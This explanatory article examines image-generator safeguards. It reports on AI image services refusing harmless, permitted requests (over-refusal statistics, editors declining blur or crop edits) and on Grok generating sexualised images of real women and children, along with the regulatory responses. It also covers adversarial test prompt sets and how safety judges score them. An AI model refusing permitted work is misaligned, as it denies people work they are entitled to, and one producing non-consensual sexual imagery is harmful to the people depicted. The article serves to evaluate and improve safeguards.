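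When AFP asked about CCDH's estimate in January, xAI sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies." Earlier that month, X had told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. In July, xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

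By November, the company behind Grok had become SpaceX Super Intelligence and its tone had changed. In a statement that month, it called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said it had "acted promptly" when people misused Grok. It also said its protections were designed to refuse any explicit image of a minor or a real person (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

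The Canadian commissioner had already disagreed about how quickly X had acted. X started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but more than ten days passed before the first technical restrictions in January. At CCDH's estimated rate, Grok would have made about 270,000 sexualised images a day in that time.

The commissioner also examined how the companies had assessed the risks beforehand. X's privacy assessment covered an earlier image model, and X did not update it for the new one until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, arguing that the account merely combined two existing services, image generation and posting. The commissioner thought the combination needed its own assessment because a picture made in a public thread is immediately visible to everyone reading it. xAI had rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a "low" risk and had not considered that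 many users might make them at once.

xAI described further measures in reply. It had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, limited image-making by non-paying users of its app, and begun searching social media for material that broke its rules. It was also developing a check that would take more account of a prompt's context. That sounds closer to the combined judgement that edits require, but in June 2026 it was still in testing.

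The commissioner found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law and recommended suspending Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner left the complaint unresolved because the companies had not yet shown that the new safeguards were effective.

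In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they had misled the public about its safety. Virginia's complaint claims that they deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has tested that claim yet. The company reports AI-generated abuse material to NCMEC, but NCMEC says that more than 90% of those reports lack the information needed to act on them, according to Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

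### Why the British investigation covers X and not xAI

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). It wanted to find out whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken steps to keep people in the UK from seeing them, removed them quickly and protected children from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

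The investigation doesn't cover xAI's standalone app, although people could use it to make the same pictures. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. X has duties under the Act when the @Grok account posts a picture in a thread, because other users can see it. The Act generally doesn't apply when somebody makes the picture alone in a chatbot, unless the picture is pornographic or the chatbot searches the internet to make it or lets users share it with one another. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app.

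Services that provide pornographic pictures must check users' ages, and in February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with this rule. On the same day, the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both companies, including how xAI had developed Grok.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom has not announced any findings about Grok.

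On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It had discovered that some accounts could, under specific conditions, see pornography on X without proving their age, but the Grok features that prompted the investigation were not the cause. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside its examination of X's duties to children without deciding whether X had met them. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and let the company respond before making a final decision. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

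## What over-filtering costs

Over-filtering causes two problems. If a developer removes too many images before training, the model never learns some of what they showed, and everyone who uses it gets a worse model, usually without knowing why. If a company checks requests and finished pictures too strictly, users don't get pictures that the model can draw. The company can loosen those checks by changing a setting, but filling the gaps in what the model learned takes more training.

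### Women missing from the training data

OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 removed about 5% of the training images, most of them acceptable. To see how filtering affected a model, OpenAI gave the prompt "a ceo" to its two test copies of GLIDE. The copy trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

The filters processed only images, but every image had a caption, so the company could measure the skew by counting words. It compared how often a handful of words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less.

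OpenAI suspected two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter for sexual content would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, for instance by rating a woman in a swimsuit as more sexual than a man in one.

The word counts don't fully explain the "ceo" result. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have made up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or 48%, of the mentions after filtering, only slightly below 50%. Perhaps the filters removed many more pictures of women from some categories than from others, or the model amplified a slight imbalance. OpenAI didn't report how many pictures it generated for the prompt, so chance may also have contributed.

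### Giving the remaining images different weights

OpenAI corrected the skew without putting any images back. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a dataset split evenly between them. If there were 500 photographs of each, 250 cats and 125 dogs would remain, and a model trained on these would probably draw cats about twice as often as dogs. Training reduces the model's error on each picture, so the developer can restore the balance by doubling the error for every dog, which makes each dog count as if it appeared twice.

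In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Let u(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered set, and f(x) how common they are in the filtered one. An ideal classifier would give these probabilities:

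P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

P(filtered | x) = f(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

Dividing the first by the second gives the image's weight, which is unrelated to the weights inside the model:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = u(x) / f(x)

Multiplying f(x) by this weight gives u(x), the original frequency. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered set and two-thirds of the filtered one, so their weight is 0.75, and each dog again counts twice as much as each cat. In OpenAI's other example, the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set. Its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered set as in the filtered one.

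The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned exactly which images the filters reject, every surviving image would look equally typical of the filtered set and get the same weight (about 0.95 if the filters had removed 5%), which would correct nothing. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could detect broad groups the filters had thinned out without confidently classifying individual images, so it trained a very simple one on the output of a small CLIP model.

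OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts that had shown the skew, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. When the company counted each caption according to its image's weight, the 14% drop in "woman" shrank to 1%, and the 6% drop in "man" became a rise of 1%. (OpenAI's post reverses the two words here, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* assigns the figures as above.) The figures for most other words improved too.

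This method removes only the bias that the filters added. The unfiltered model already generated more male chief executives than female ones, and the weights return the filtered model to that imbalance. The weights also can't replace the images that were filtered out. Counting one photograph of a woman four times doesn't add photographs of three other women, or of any pose that the filters removed completely.

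For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow filters for particular kinds, such as graphic sexualization. OpenAI says this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, but it published no measurement of either effect.

OpenAI's later figures don't isolate the effect of the filters. The 2023 system card describes the people in DALL·E 3's pictures as disproportionately female. But when OpenAI tested the same model in 2025 with prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", 86% of the people it drew were male. For the newer generator in GPT-4o, the figure was 79%. The prompts may explain much of the contradiction, and ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts also affects who appears.

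### Human figures in Stable Diffusion

Users of Stable Diffusion have complained about how it draws bodies. For version 2.0, at least part of the cause is documented. Stability AI said its strict filter had removed many pictures of people from the training data. The company had access to that data, but its explanation does not come from a controlled experiment. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder from its predecessor, which could have made some familiar prompts work less well.

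When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users shared pictures of people lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs. Many blamed the removal of nudes from the training data. They may have been right, since it is hard to learn how a body fits together from clothed bodies alone. But this is conjecture, because the model also had a new design and was smaller than the largest version in its family, and no public experiment separates these possible causes.

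### How a quality test can miss the damage

These complaints can be true without contradicting the 2026 experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, which found no measurable loss of quality from filtering.

One reason is that the experiment removed very little. Only 1.2% of the images counted as unsafe, and about two-fifths of those, or half a percent of the whole set, were nude or sexual. OpenAI's filters removed 5%. Ziv and Sharif's cut-off removed up to a tenth of their dataset, and Stability AI's cut-off for version 2.0 was stricter. The images in the 2026 experiment also came mostly from generators whose makers had already tried to exclude nudity, so the filter had few borderline pictures of people to remove by mistake.

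The other reason is that FID and the scores for prompt matching and human preference each summarize 30,000 pictures, which the model generated from captions of everyday photographs. If one caption in a hundred described somebody lying down, and the filtered model got every one of those pictures wrong, the other 99% would largely hide the failure.

A skew in who appears may not affect such scores at all. A picture of a male chief executive fits the prompt "a ceo" as well as a picture of a female one, so a model that drew only men could still get full marks. Testers have to check for this kind of damage specifically, by counting the men and women drawn for neutral prompts or checking limbs in difficult poses. Creţu and colleagues prompted for playgrounds and mothers, and found that removing children had spoiled the playgrounds and made the mothers look older.

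### Why most of what a check flags can be harmless

Precision falls as unwanted pictures become rarer, so a check that makes few mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it flags something. If r is the recall, f the share of acceptable pictures that the check wrongly flags, and π the share of all pictures that are truly unwanted, then:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The table applies this to a million pictures screened by a good classifier, which catches 95% of the unwanted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

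| Unwanted pictures | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A company that tested it on a set where half the pictures were unwanted would measure 99% precision, but could then deploy it and find that nearly everything it blocked was harmless.

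OpenAI measured a recall of 88.1% and a false-positive rate of 10.4% for DALL·E 3's racy-image classifier on one test set. If one picture in a thousand were racy, a classifier with those rates would produce about 118 false alarms for every correct flag. The test pictures were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the true ratio should have been lower. OpenAI also reduced the effect of false alarms by having the generator try again.

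In May 2022, when DALL·E 2 was open only to invited users, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. For every million images downloaded or shared, OpenAI therefore flagged fewer than 500, perhaps 150 correctly and 350 wrongly. A system that wrongly flags 350 acceptable images in a million is very accurate by most standards, but more than two-thirds of its flags were mistaken.

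Those mistakes probably did users little harm, because a person looked at the flagged image before OpenAI closed an account. But with an automatic block, the user gets the refusal at once, and usually nobody checks whether it was right.

### How often image services refuse harmless requests

In 2025, OpenAI published figures for wrongful refusals by the image generator in GPT-4o. Its "not_overrefuse" score measures the share of requests allowed by its policies that the system does not refuse, so a score of 0.941 means the system wrongly refused 5.9% of them. The table converts all the scores this way. "Filters only" means the blocks on prompts and finished images, and "all" adds the chat model's own refusals.

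| Test | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, all | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written requests | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content, human-curated | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content, machine-written | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

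On the outside testers' requests, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. That might be worthwhile if the unsafe pictures were sexual deepfakes, but not if they were cartoon fights. In the third row, which is closest to ordinary use, the system wrongly refused fewer than 1% of requests. Over-filtering mostly affects people whose requests resemble forbidden ones.

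The score counts only mistakes under OpenAI's own rules. In 2023, the company treated nudity in a medical setting as a violation, so refusing to draw it counted as correct. Its 2025 Model Spec allows exceptions for scientific contexts, so the same refusal could now count as a mistake. A company could improve its score by banning more, because refusals its policy requires don't count as mistakes.

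Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its card for Images 2.5 gives such a figure. The newer model let through slightly fewer unsafe pictures in OpenAI's tests, but readers can't tell whether it also refused more harmless requests.

Researchers have tried to measure wrongful refusals from outside the companies. In the largest test, *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 4,600 prompts, across nine categories, that sound risky but ask for something acceptable. They ran a sample of these on several systems and also made harmful counterparts for most of the sample. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each system refused.

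| System | Sexual, harmless | Sexual, harmful | Violent, harmless | Violent, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% | 15.0% | 53.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 34.0% | 69.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its checker | 7.5% | 16.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

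Across all categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but their results for sexual content suggest companies have some room to improve. The first four systems refused almost every harmful prompt, yet Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless ones as DALL·E 3 did through the developer interface. On violence, FLUX1.1 Pro hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless prompts.

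These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, because they wanted borderline cases. They ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its lowest tolerance for risky content. They also told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite their prompts, which is one way it avoids refusals. All of these systems are now at least two years old.

Cheng and colleagues then ran a separate test in which a language model rephrased the harmless prompts. In the sexual category, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7%, but Imagen 3 still refused about half. Only two-thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, so some users would have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

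Newer tests show the same gap between ordinary and borderline requests. *AtelierEval* (2026), which tests how well people and language models write prompts, used 7,200 prompts for expert-designed tasks. One system, Flux-Pro, refused five of them, and the others refused none. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) instead asked for pictures on subjects that invite stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of these requests, and for 44% of those about race. Some of the prompts were offensive, but the system also refused neutral ones, such as a request about women's position in Bangladeshi society. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3%, so a system can handle such subjects with far fewer refusals than Google's.

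In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. One refusal doesn't show how often this happens, but it looks like the kind of mistake a filter makes when a phrase triggers it regardless of the request's purpose.

In photo editing, the picture can also trigger a refusal, even when the instruction is harmless. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial editors, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, instructions such as adjusting the brightness, cropping, or obscuring sensitive details. Some of the pictures were safe but related to a risky subject, such as violence. The Gemini editor refused 10.9% of the harmless edits to these pictures, compared with 3.6% for 200 everyday photographs. The OpenAI editor refused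 7.0% and 0.7%. Photoshop users have reported similar refusals when the picture included a clothed woman.

The two editors also refused about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe picture. A newspaper might make such a request to blur a dead man's face before publication. The editors were nearly as likely to refuse these requests as neutral edits to unsafe pictures, such as improving the image quality. They accepted more than three-quarters of the neutral edits, so they weren't applying a blanket ban on uploads that show serious violence, which a company might reasonably do.

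### Whether to allow lawful nudity and violence

Many refusals are deliberate, because the company has decided to exclude some lawful pictures. Midjourney and Adobe are strict about nudity, OpenAI and Google allow exceptions depending on context, and xAI permits the most.

The case for strict limits begins with who is harmed by a mistake, and how badly. A user who is wrongly refused loses a picture and some time, while a woman whose colleague makes a nude picture of her without her consent can suffer for years. If those are the two possible errors, a company should accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one such picture.

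Supporters of looser rules can accept all of that and still object to a general ban. The argument concerns harm to real people and children, and an anatomical chart or a nude in the style of Titian doesn't harm them. A company could refuse every sexual edit of a real person and still let a medical student generate an anatomical diagram.

GPT-4o's image generator had a classifier that sorted uploaded pictures into photorealistic adults, photorealistic children and everything else. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children and tested it on nearly 4,000 pictures. It found 97% of the 1,113 children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children, about 270, showed something else. It also failed to recognise 22% of the adults as adults. OpenAI used the label to stop people from editing photographs of children, so some adults presumably couldn't edit pictures of themselves.

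Both sides can use these numbers. Missing 3% of children may be tolerable when the classifier is one of several checks on ordinary edits, but it is much harder to accept when the classifier is used to decide whose nude picture a service will make. The figures are for photographs, so they are a weaker argument against allowing paintings, sculpture and medical drawings, where a mistake is less likely to expose a real person.

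A service can't verify a user's claim to have a good purpose, which is another argument for strict rules, but it can judge what the picture itself shows. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image checkers that can follow different policies, divides visible features into triggers and exemptions. Triggers include exposed genitals, ulcerated skin and internal organs. Exemptions include medical or educational illustration, and nudity that belongs to a cultural custom or to a sport such as sumo. A photograph of a severe skin disease could therefore match a trigger but be allowed under an exemption, without the service having to trust the user. However, a determined user could make a sexual picture look medical, so the checker needs to recognise more than medical labels.

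The argument for strict filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because no check on the finished picture will catch what the exemption lets through. Mostaque objected to having both children and sexual content in an open model because of what users could combine after downloading it. A hosted service, by contrast, can permit a classical nude and still block the next request. Developers therefore have a reason to filter an open model's training data more heavily than a hosted model's, even though the open model may then draw bodies less well.

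Grok is the obvious warning against permissive rules. Defenders of such rules could fairly put part of the blame on xAI's checks, because the worst pictures showed real women and children, whom xAI claimed to protect in its policy. But that doesn't help their case much, because a company that allows nudity has to tell invented adults from real ones every time, whereas Adobe can refuse both.

Strict rules also burden some people more than others. If classifiers treat women's bodies as more sexual than men's, as OpenAI suspected its own did, a ban on sexual content will block harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. People who photograph nudes or illustrate surgery for a living will meet refusals every day, while most users never see one. Photographers can still edit by hand under Adobe's ban, but someone who wants a new picture has no such fallback and may turn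 to an open-weight model with no checks.

Strict limits can even hinder safety research. For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers wanted to test image checkers on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they were harmful. They planned to edit safe pictures into harmful ones and harmful ones into safe ones, but Google's Nano Banana wouldn't produce explicit harmful content, so they could only make harmful pictures safe. Google had good reason to refuse, since it couldn't easily distinguish the researchers from anyone else, but the test was narrower than they had intended.

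Filters should treat violence in the news differently from nudity in art. A newspaper reporting on a massacre needs real photographs, and a realistic generated image could be mistaken for evidence of something that never happened. An exception for news therefore makes more sense for editing, where a journalist may need to crop or blur a real photograph, than for generating new images. OpenAI's rules for the GPT-4o image generator partly reflected this distinction. They generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional contexts, but aimed to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in certain contexts. Under such rules, the history teacher could generate a painting of the field hospital but might be refused a photorealistic image of it.

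## Measuring whether the safeguards work

To test its safeguards, a company usually gives its generator a set of prompts, has a person or a program judge the pictures, and counts the failures. Two honest tests of the same generator can produce failure rates that differ severalfold, depending on how each step is done.

### The parts of a test

A test needs prompts, a number of pictures for each prompt, a judge that decides which pictures break the rules, and a rate that summarizes the verdicts. The number of pictures matters because the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture one time and an unacceptable one the next. If a tester asks for the field hospital four times and one picture is gory enough to break the policy, only a quarter of the pictures failed, but the prompt still produced a forbidden picture.

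*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a rate for each way of counting. With N prompts and K pictures per prompt, let b be 1 for an unsafe picture and 0 for a safe one:

picture rate = (1/NK) × Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

prompt rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ

A prompt counts as a failure in the prompt rate if any of its K pictures is unsafe, so the rate tends to rise as testers generate more pictures. Friedrich and colleagues used a model trained on filtered data to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture, and only 2% gave an unsafe picture every time. A company can use the picture rate to estimate how many unsafe pictures it will show. The prompt rate better reflects what a persistent user could get.

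*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures how bad the worst pictures are, which neither rate does. The researchers take 25 of the test pictures at random, note the highest score that an NSFW classifier gives any of them, and average this over many batches. A model that rarely fails but occasionally produces something extreme would have a low picture rate and a high score on this measure.

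### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Safeguards can fail against adversarial prompts, fail in ordinary use, or refuse acceptable requests. Testers need different prompts to measure each problem, and a single rate can combine them. For example, the filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues tested scored 16.6% overall because nine in ten of their prompts were adversarial. If half had been adversarial, it would have scored just under 10%.

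A company can't work out how many unsafe pictures its users receive from an adversarial test alone. It also needs to know what share of requests, a, are adversarial:

unsafe pictures shown = M × [a × F₁ + (1 − a) × F₂]

M is the number of pictures people make, F₁ is the failure rate on adversarial requests, and F₂ is the failure rate on all others. Suppose people make 3 billion pictures a week, one request in a thousand is adversarial, and 1% of those produce an unsafe picture. That gives 30,000 unsafe pictures a week. If one in 100,000 of the other requests also produced an unsafe picture, they would add about 30,000 more. A safeguard that dealt only with adversarial requests would then do nothing about roughly half of the unsafe pictures.

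Neither failure rate includes wrongful refusals. A service that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on an adversarial test, so testers also need prompts that a service should accept, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4o's image generator. According to *InGuard* (2026), most public prompt sets contain only risky prompts. One exception, Six-CD, also includes risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted and ordinary captions from the web. Neither kind of harmless prompt is designed to test borderline requests, such as the field hospital.

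### OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI published test results for two new image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. It wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, gave the same ones to all three models, and tested the whole system with its safeguards on. Each prompt led to a harmless picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The first three columns of figures are for Sunburst.

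| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Flare | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |

Sunburst let through about the same share of unsafe pictures in the sexual and violent categories, but for different reasons. OpenAI's checks blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts, while most of the violent prompts produced pictures that OpenAI's grader rated harmless. The model may have drawn something milder than the prompt described, or the policy may allow enough violence that many of the pictures were acceptable. OpenAI doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a fault in the blocking system would probably expose users to far more sexual pictures than violent ones.

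OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but 193 is the smallest number that fits all its percentages for sexual content. If there were 193 prompts, the fall from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst would be a change from four unsafe pictures to one, with Flare showing two. A set of 386 prompts would also fit, with twice as many unsafe pictures for each model.

A change this small could easily be luck. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two versions gave different results. If the versions were equally good, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. At best, Sunburst fixed three of the four failures and added none. Three prompts would all favour the same version by chance 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%.

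For violence, the percentages fit 467 prompts, with nine unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and three from Sunburst. If Sunburst had fixed six failures and added none, the p-value would have been 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%, which is significant. But OpenAI reports no significant change in the number of unsafe pictures shown. If the count of 467 is right, Sunburst must have failed on at least one violent prompt that Images 2.0 had handled safely.

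Each rate is also very uncertain. One failure in 193 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.9%, and four failures with a rate from 0.6% to 5.2%. Sunburst's best score, 0.00% for extremism, appears to be based on only 39 prompts. A system that failed 7% of the time would pass all 39 in about one of every 17 tests.

Sunburst may still be safer than Images 2.0. It showed unsafe pictures at a lower rate in seven of the nine policy areas, at the same rate for hate, and at a higher rate only in a category that covers various kinds of wrongdoing. The evidence that the model itself changed is better, because the overall share of harmless pictures rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI made about 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so around three could have passed the 5% significance threshold by chance, but twelve passed it.

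In OpenAI's September test, which ran both versions on the same test, Sunburst let through 1.09% and Images 2.0 let through 1.64%. The April system card reported only 0.87% for Images 2.0 in its standard mode, so comparing that figure with Sunburst's would make Images 2.0 look better. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two Images 2.0 figures differ, but it may have used harder prompts or a stricter grader in September.

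### Public prompt sets

Researchers outside the companies often use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues used to test Safe Latent Diffusion. Schramowski's team searched Lexica, a site that displays pictures made with Stable Diffusion, for unsafe keywords and collected the prompts behind the top 250 results for each keyword. Lexica matched the keywords to the pictures rather than to the prompts' wording, so many of the prompts contain no offensive words. How toxic a prompt sounded was only weakly related to how often it produced inappropriate pictures. I2P is therefore useful for testing whether a model produces inappropriate pictures from prompts that a word filter would miss.

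I2P covers seven themes and defines "inappropriate" broadly. *Ethical-Lens* (2024) describes the definition as including content that is offensive, insulting or likely to cause anxiety. A company that allows horror art could therefore score badly on I2P even if it followed its own policy perfectly.

Newer prompt sets produce risky pictures more often. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* rated 32% of the pictures from I2P prompts as risky, compared with 74% of those from its own 6,432 prompts. The researchers started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o make them clearer, removed near-duplicates, and ran the rest on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They then discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended risky content.

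That last step makes the comparison between models less fair. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest risk of the eight models tested, at 92.3%, but the researchers had selected the prompts partly for their success on that model. HiDream wasn't used in the selection and still reached 90.3%, so the selection can't fully explain why newer models tend to do worse. Six-CD has a similar bias, since it keeps only prompts that produced unsafe pictures in at least four of five attempts.

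The average in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also covers more than sex and violence, since its 14 categories include company logos, cartoon characters and political figures. The model PixArt produced explicit sexual pictures for 21% of the relevant prompts and bloody ones for 91%, so its average of 77% is a poor guide to either rate. An average can also hide differences in how well a filter works on each category. Adding LAION's NSFW detector to Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the rate for explicit sexual content from 97.6% to 17.2%, but lowered the rate for bloody content only from 67.6% to 67.0%.

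Some published tests are very small. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 95 prompts for nudity and 150 for violence. The researchers took the violence prompts from I2P, choosing those for which the Q16 classifier had flagged at least 95% of the pictures, and then used Q16 to judge the new pictures too. If Q16 wrongly flags a certain kind of scene, the test includes prompts for that scene and then wrongly counts the resulting pictures as safeguard failures.

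### What the judges count as unsafe

Papers that use the same detector can apply different standards. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, at a threshold of 0.6. In its I2P test, a picture counts as inappropriate if NudeNet finds any of these or if Q16 flags it, so a picture of a man asleep on a beach could count. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because lower settings produce many false positives.

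LlavaGuard, the judge that Friedrich and colleagues mainly relied on, follows a written policy instead. The policy, described in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), has nine categories, each with a list of what a picture may show and a list of what it may not. A user can move an item from one list to the other or allow a whole category. A picture can belong to a category without breaking the policy. In ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, LlavaGuard put about 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and drugs but flagged only 11,000 of them as breaking the policy.

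Helff and colleagues compared LlavaGuard with other judges on 824 test examples.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (larger version) | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.6% | 100% |

LlavaGuard had an advantage because the team had labelled the test pictures under LlavaGuard's policy and trained it on other pictures from the same collection. In a separate check on pictures from several datasets, people agreed with 88% of its safety ratings.

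OpenAI's moderation tool did much better in a different test. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, then compared the results of three automated tools with those labels. OpenAI's tool matched the labels 89.2% of the time, a classifier from an earlier study 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker 59.0%. The two tests used different pictures and definitions of "unsafe", so a tool that does well on one test may do poorly on another.

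### Why judges disagree about the rate but often agree on the ranking

Judges can give rates that differ by a factor of two for the same pictures and still put the models in the same order. Suppose a share q of a model's pictures is truly unsafe. A judge with recall r, which wrongly flags a share f of the safe pictures, will report this rate:

measured rate = f + (r − f) × q

If r is greater than f, the measured rate rises with the true rate. The table shows two invented judges. Judge A has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 10% of safe pictures, while Judge B has a recall of 50% and wrongly flags 2%.

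| True unsafe rate | Judge A reports | Judge B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 10% | 18.0% | 6.8% |
| Model 2: 20% | 26.0% | 11.6% |

Neither judge gets the rates right, but both score the second model as worse. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, and saw a similar pattern when four judges scored the models' pictures.

| Judge | Filtered training data | Original training data |
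|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 9.2% | 11.0% |

Part of the gap arises because many of the prompts were for images of violence, weapons or self-harm, which Stable Diffusion's checker doesn't screen for.

The formula guarantees the same order only if each judge's error rates stay the same from model to model, and they don't always. LlamaGuard 3 flagged about ten times as many of the training images as LlavaGuard did, but only about half as many of the generated pictures, so neither is consistently stricter. In the tests by Leng and colleagues, one pair of models changed places depending on the judge. On a set of detailed prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large looked safer than Janus when OpenAI's tool was the judge, but less safe when the runner-up was, at 38% against 31%.

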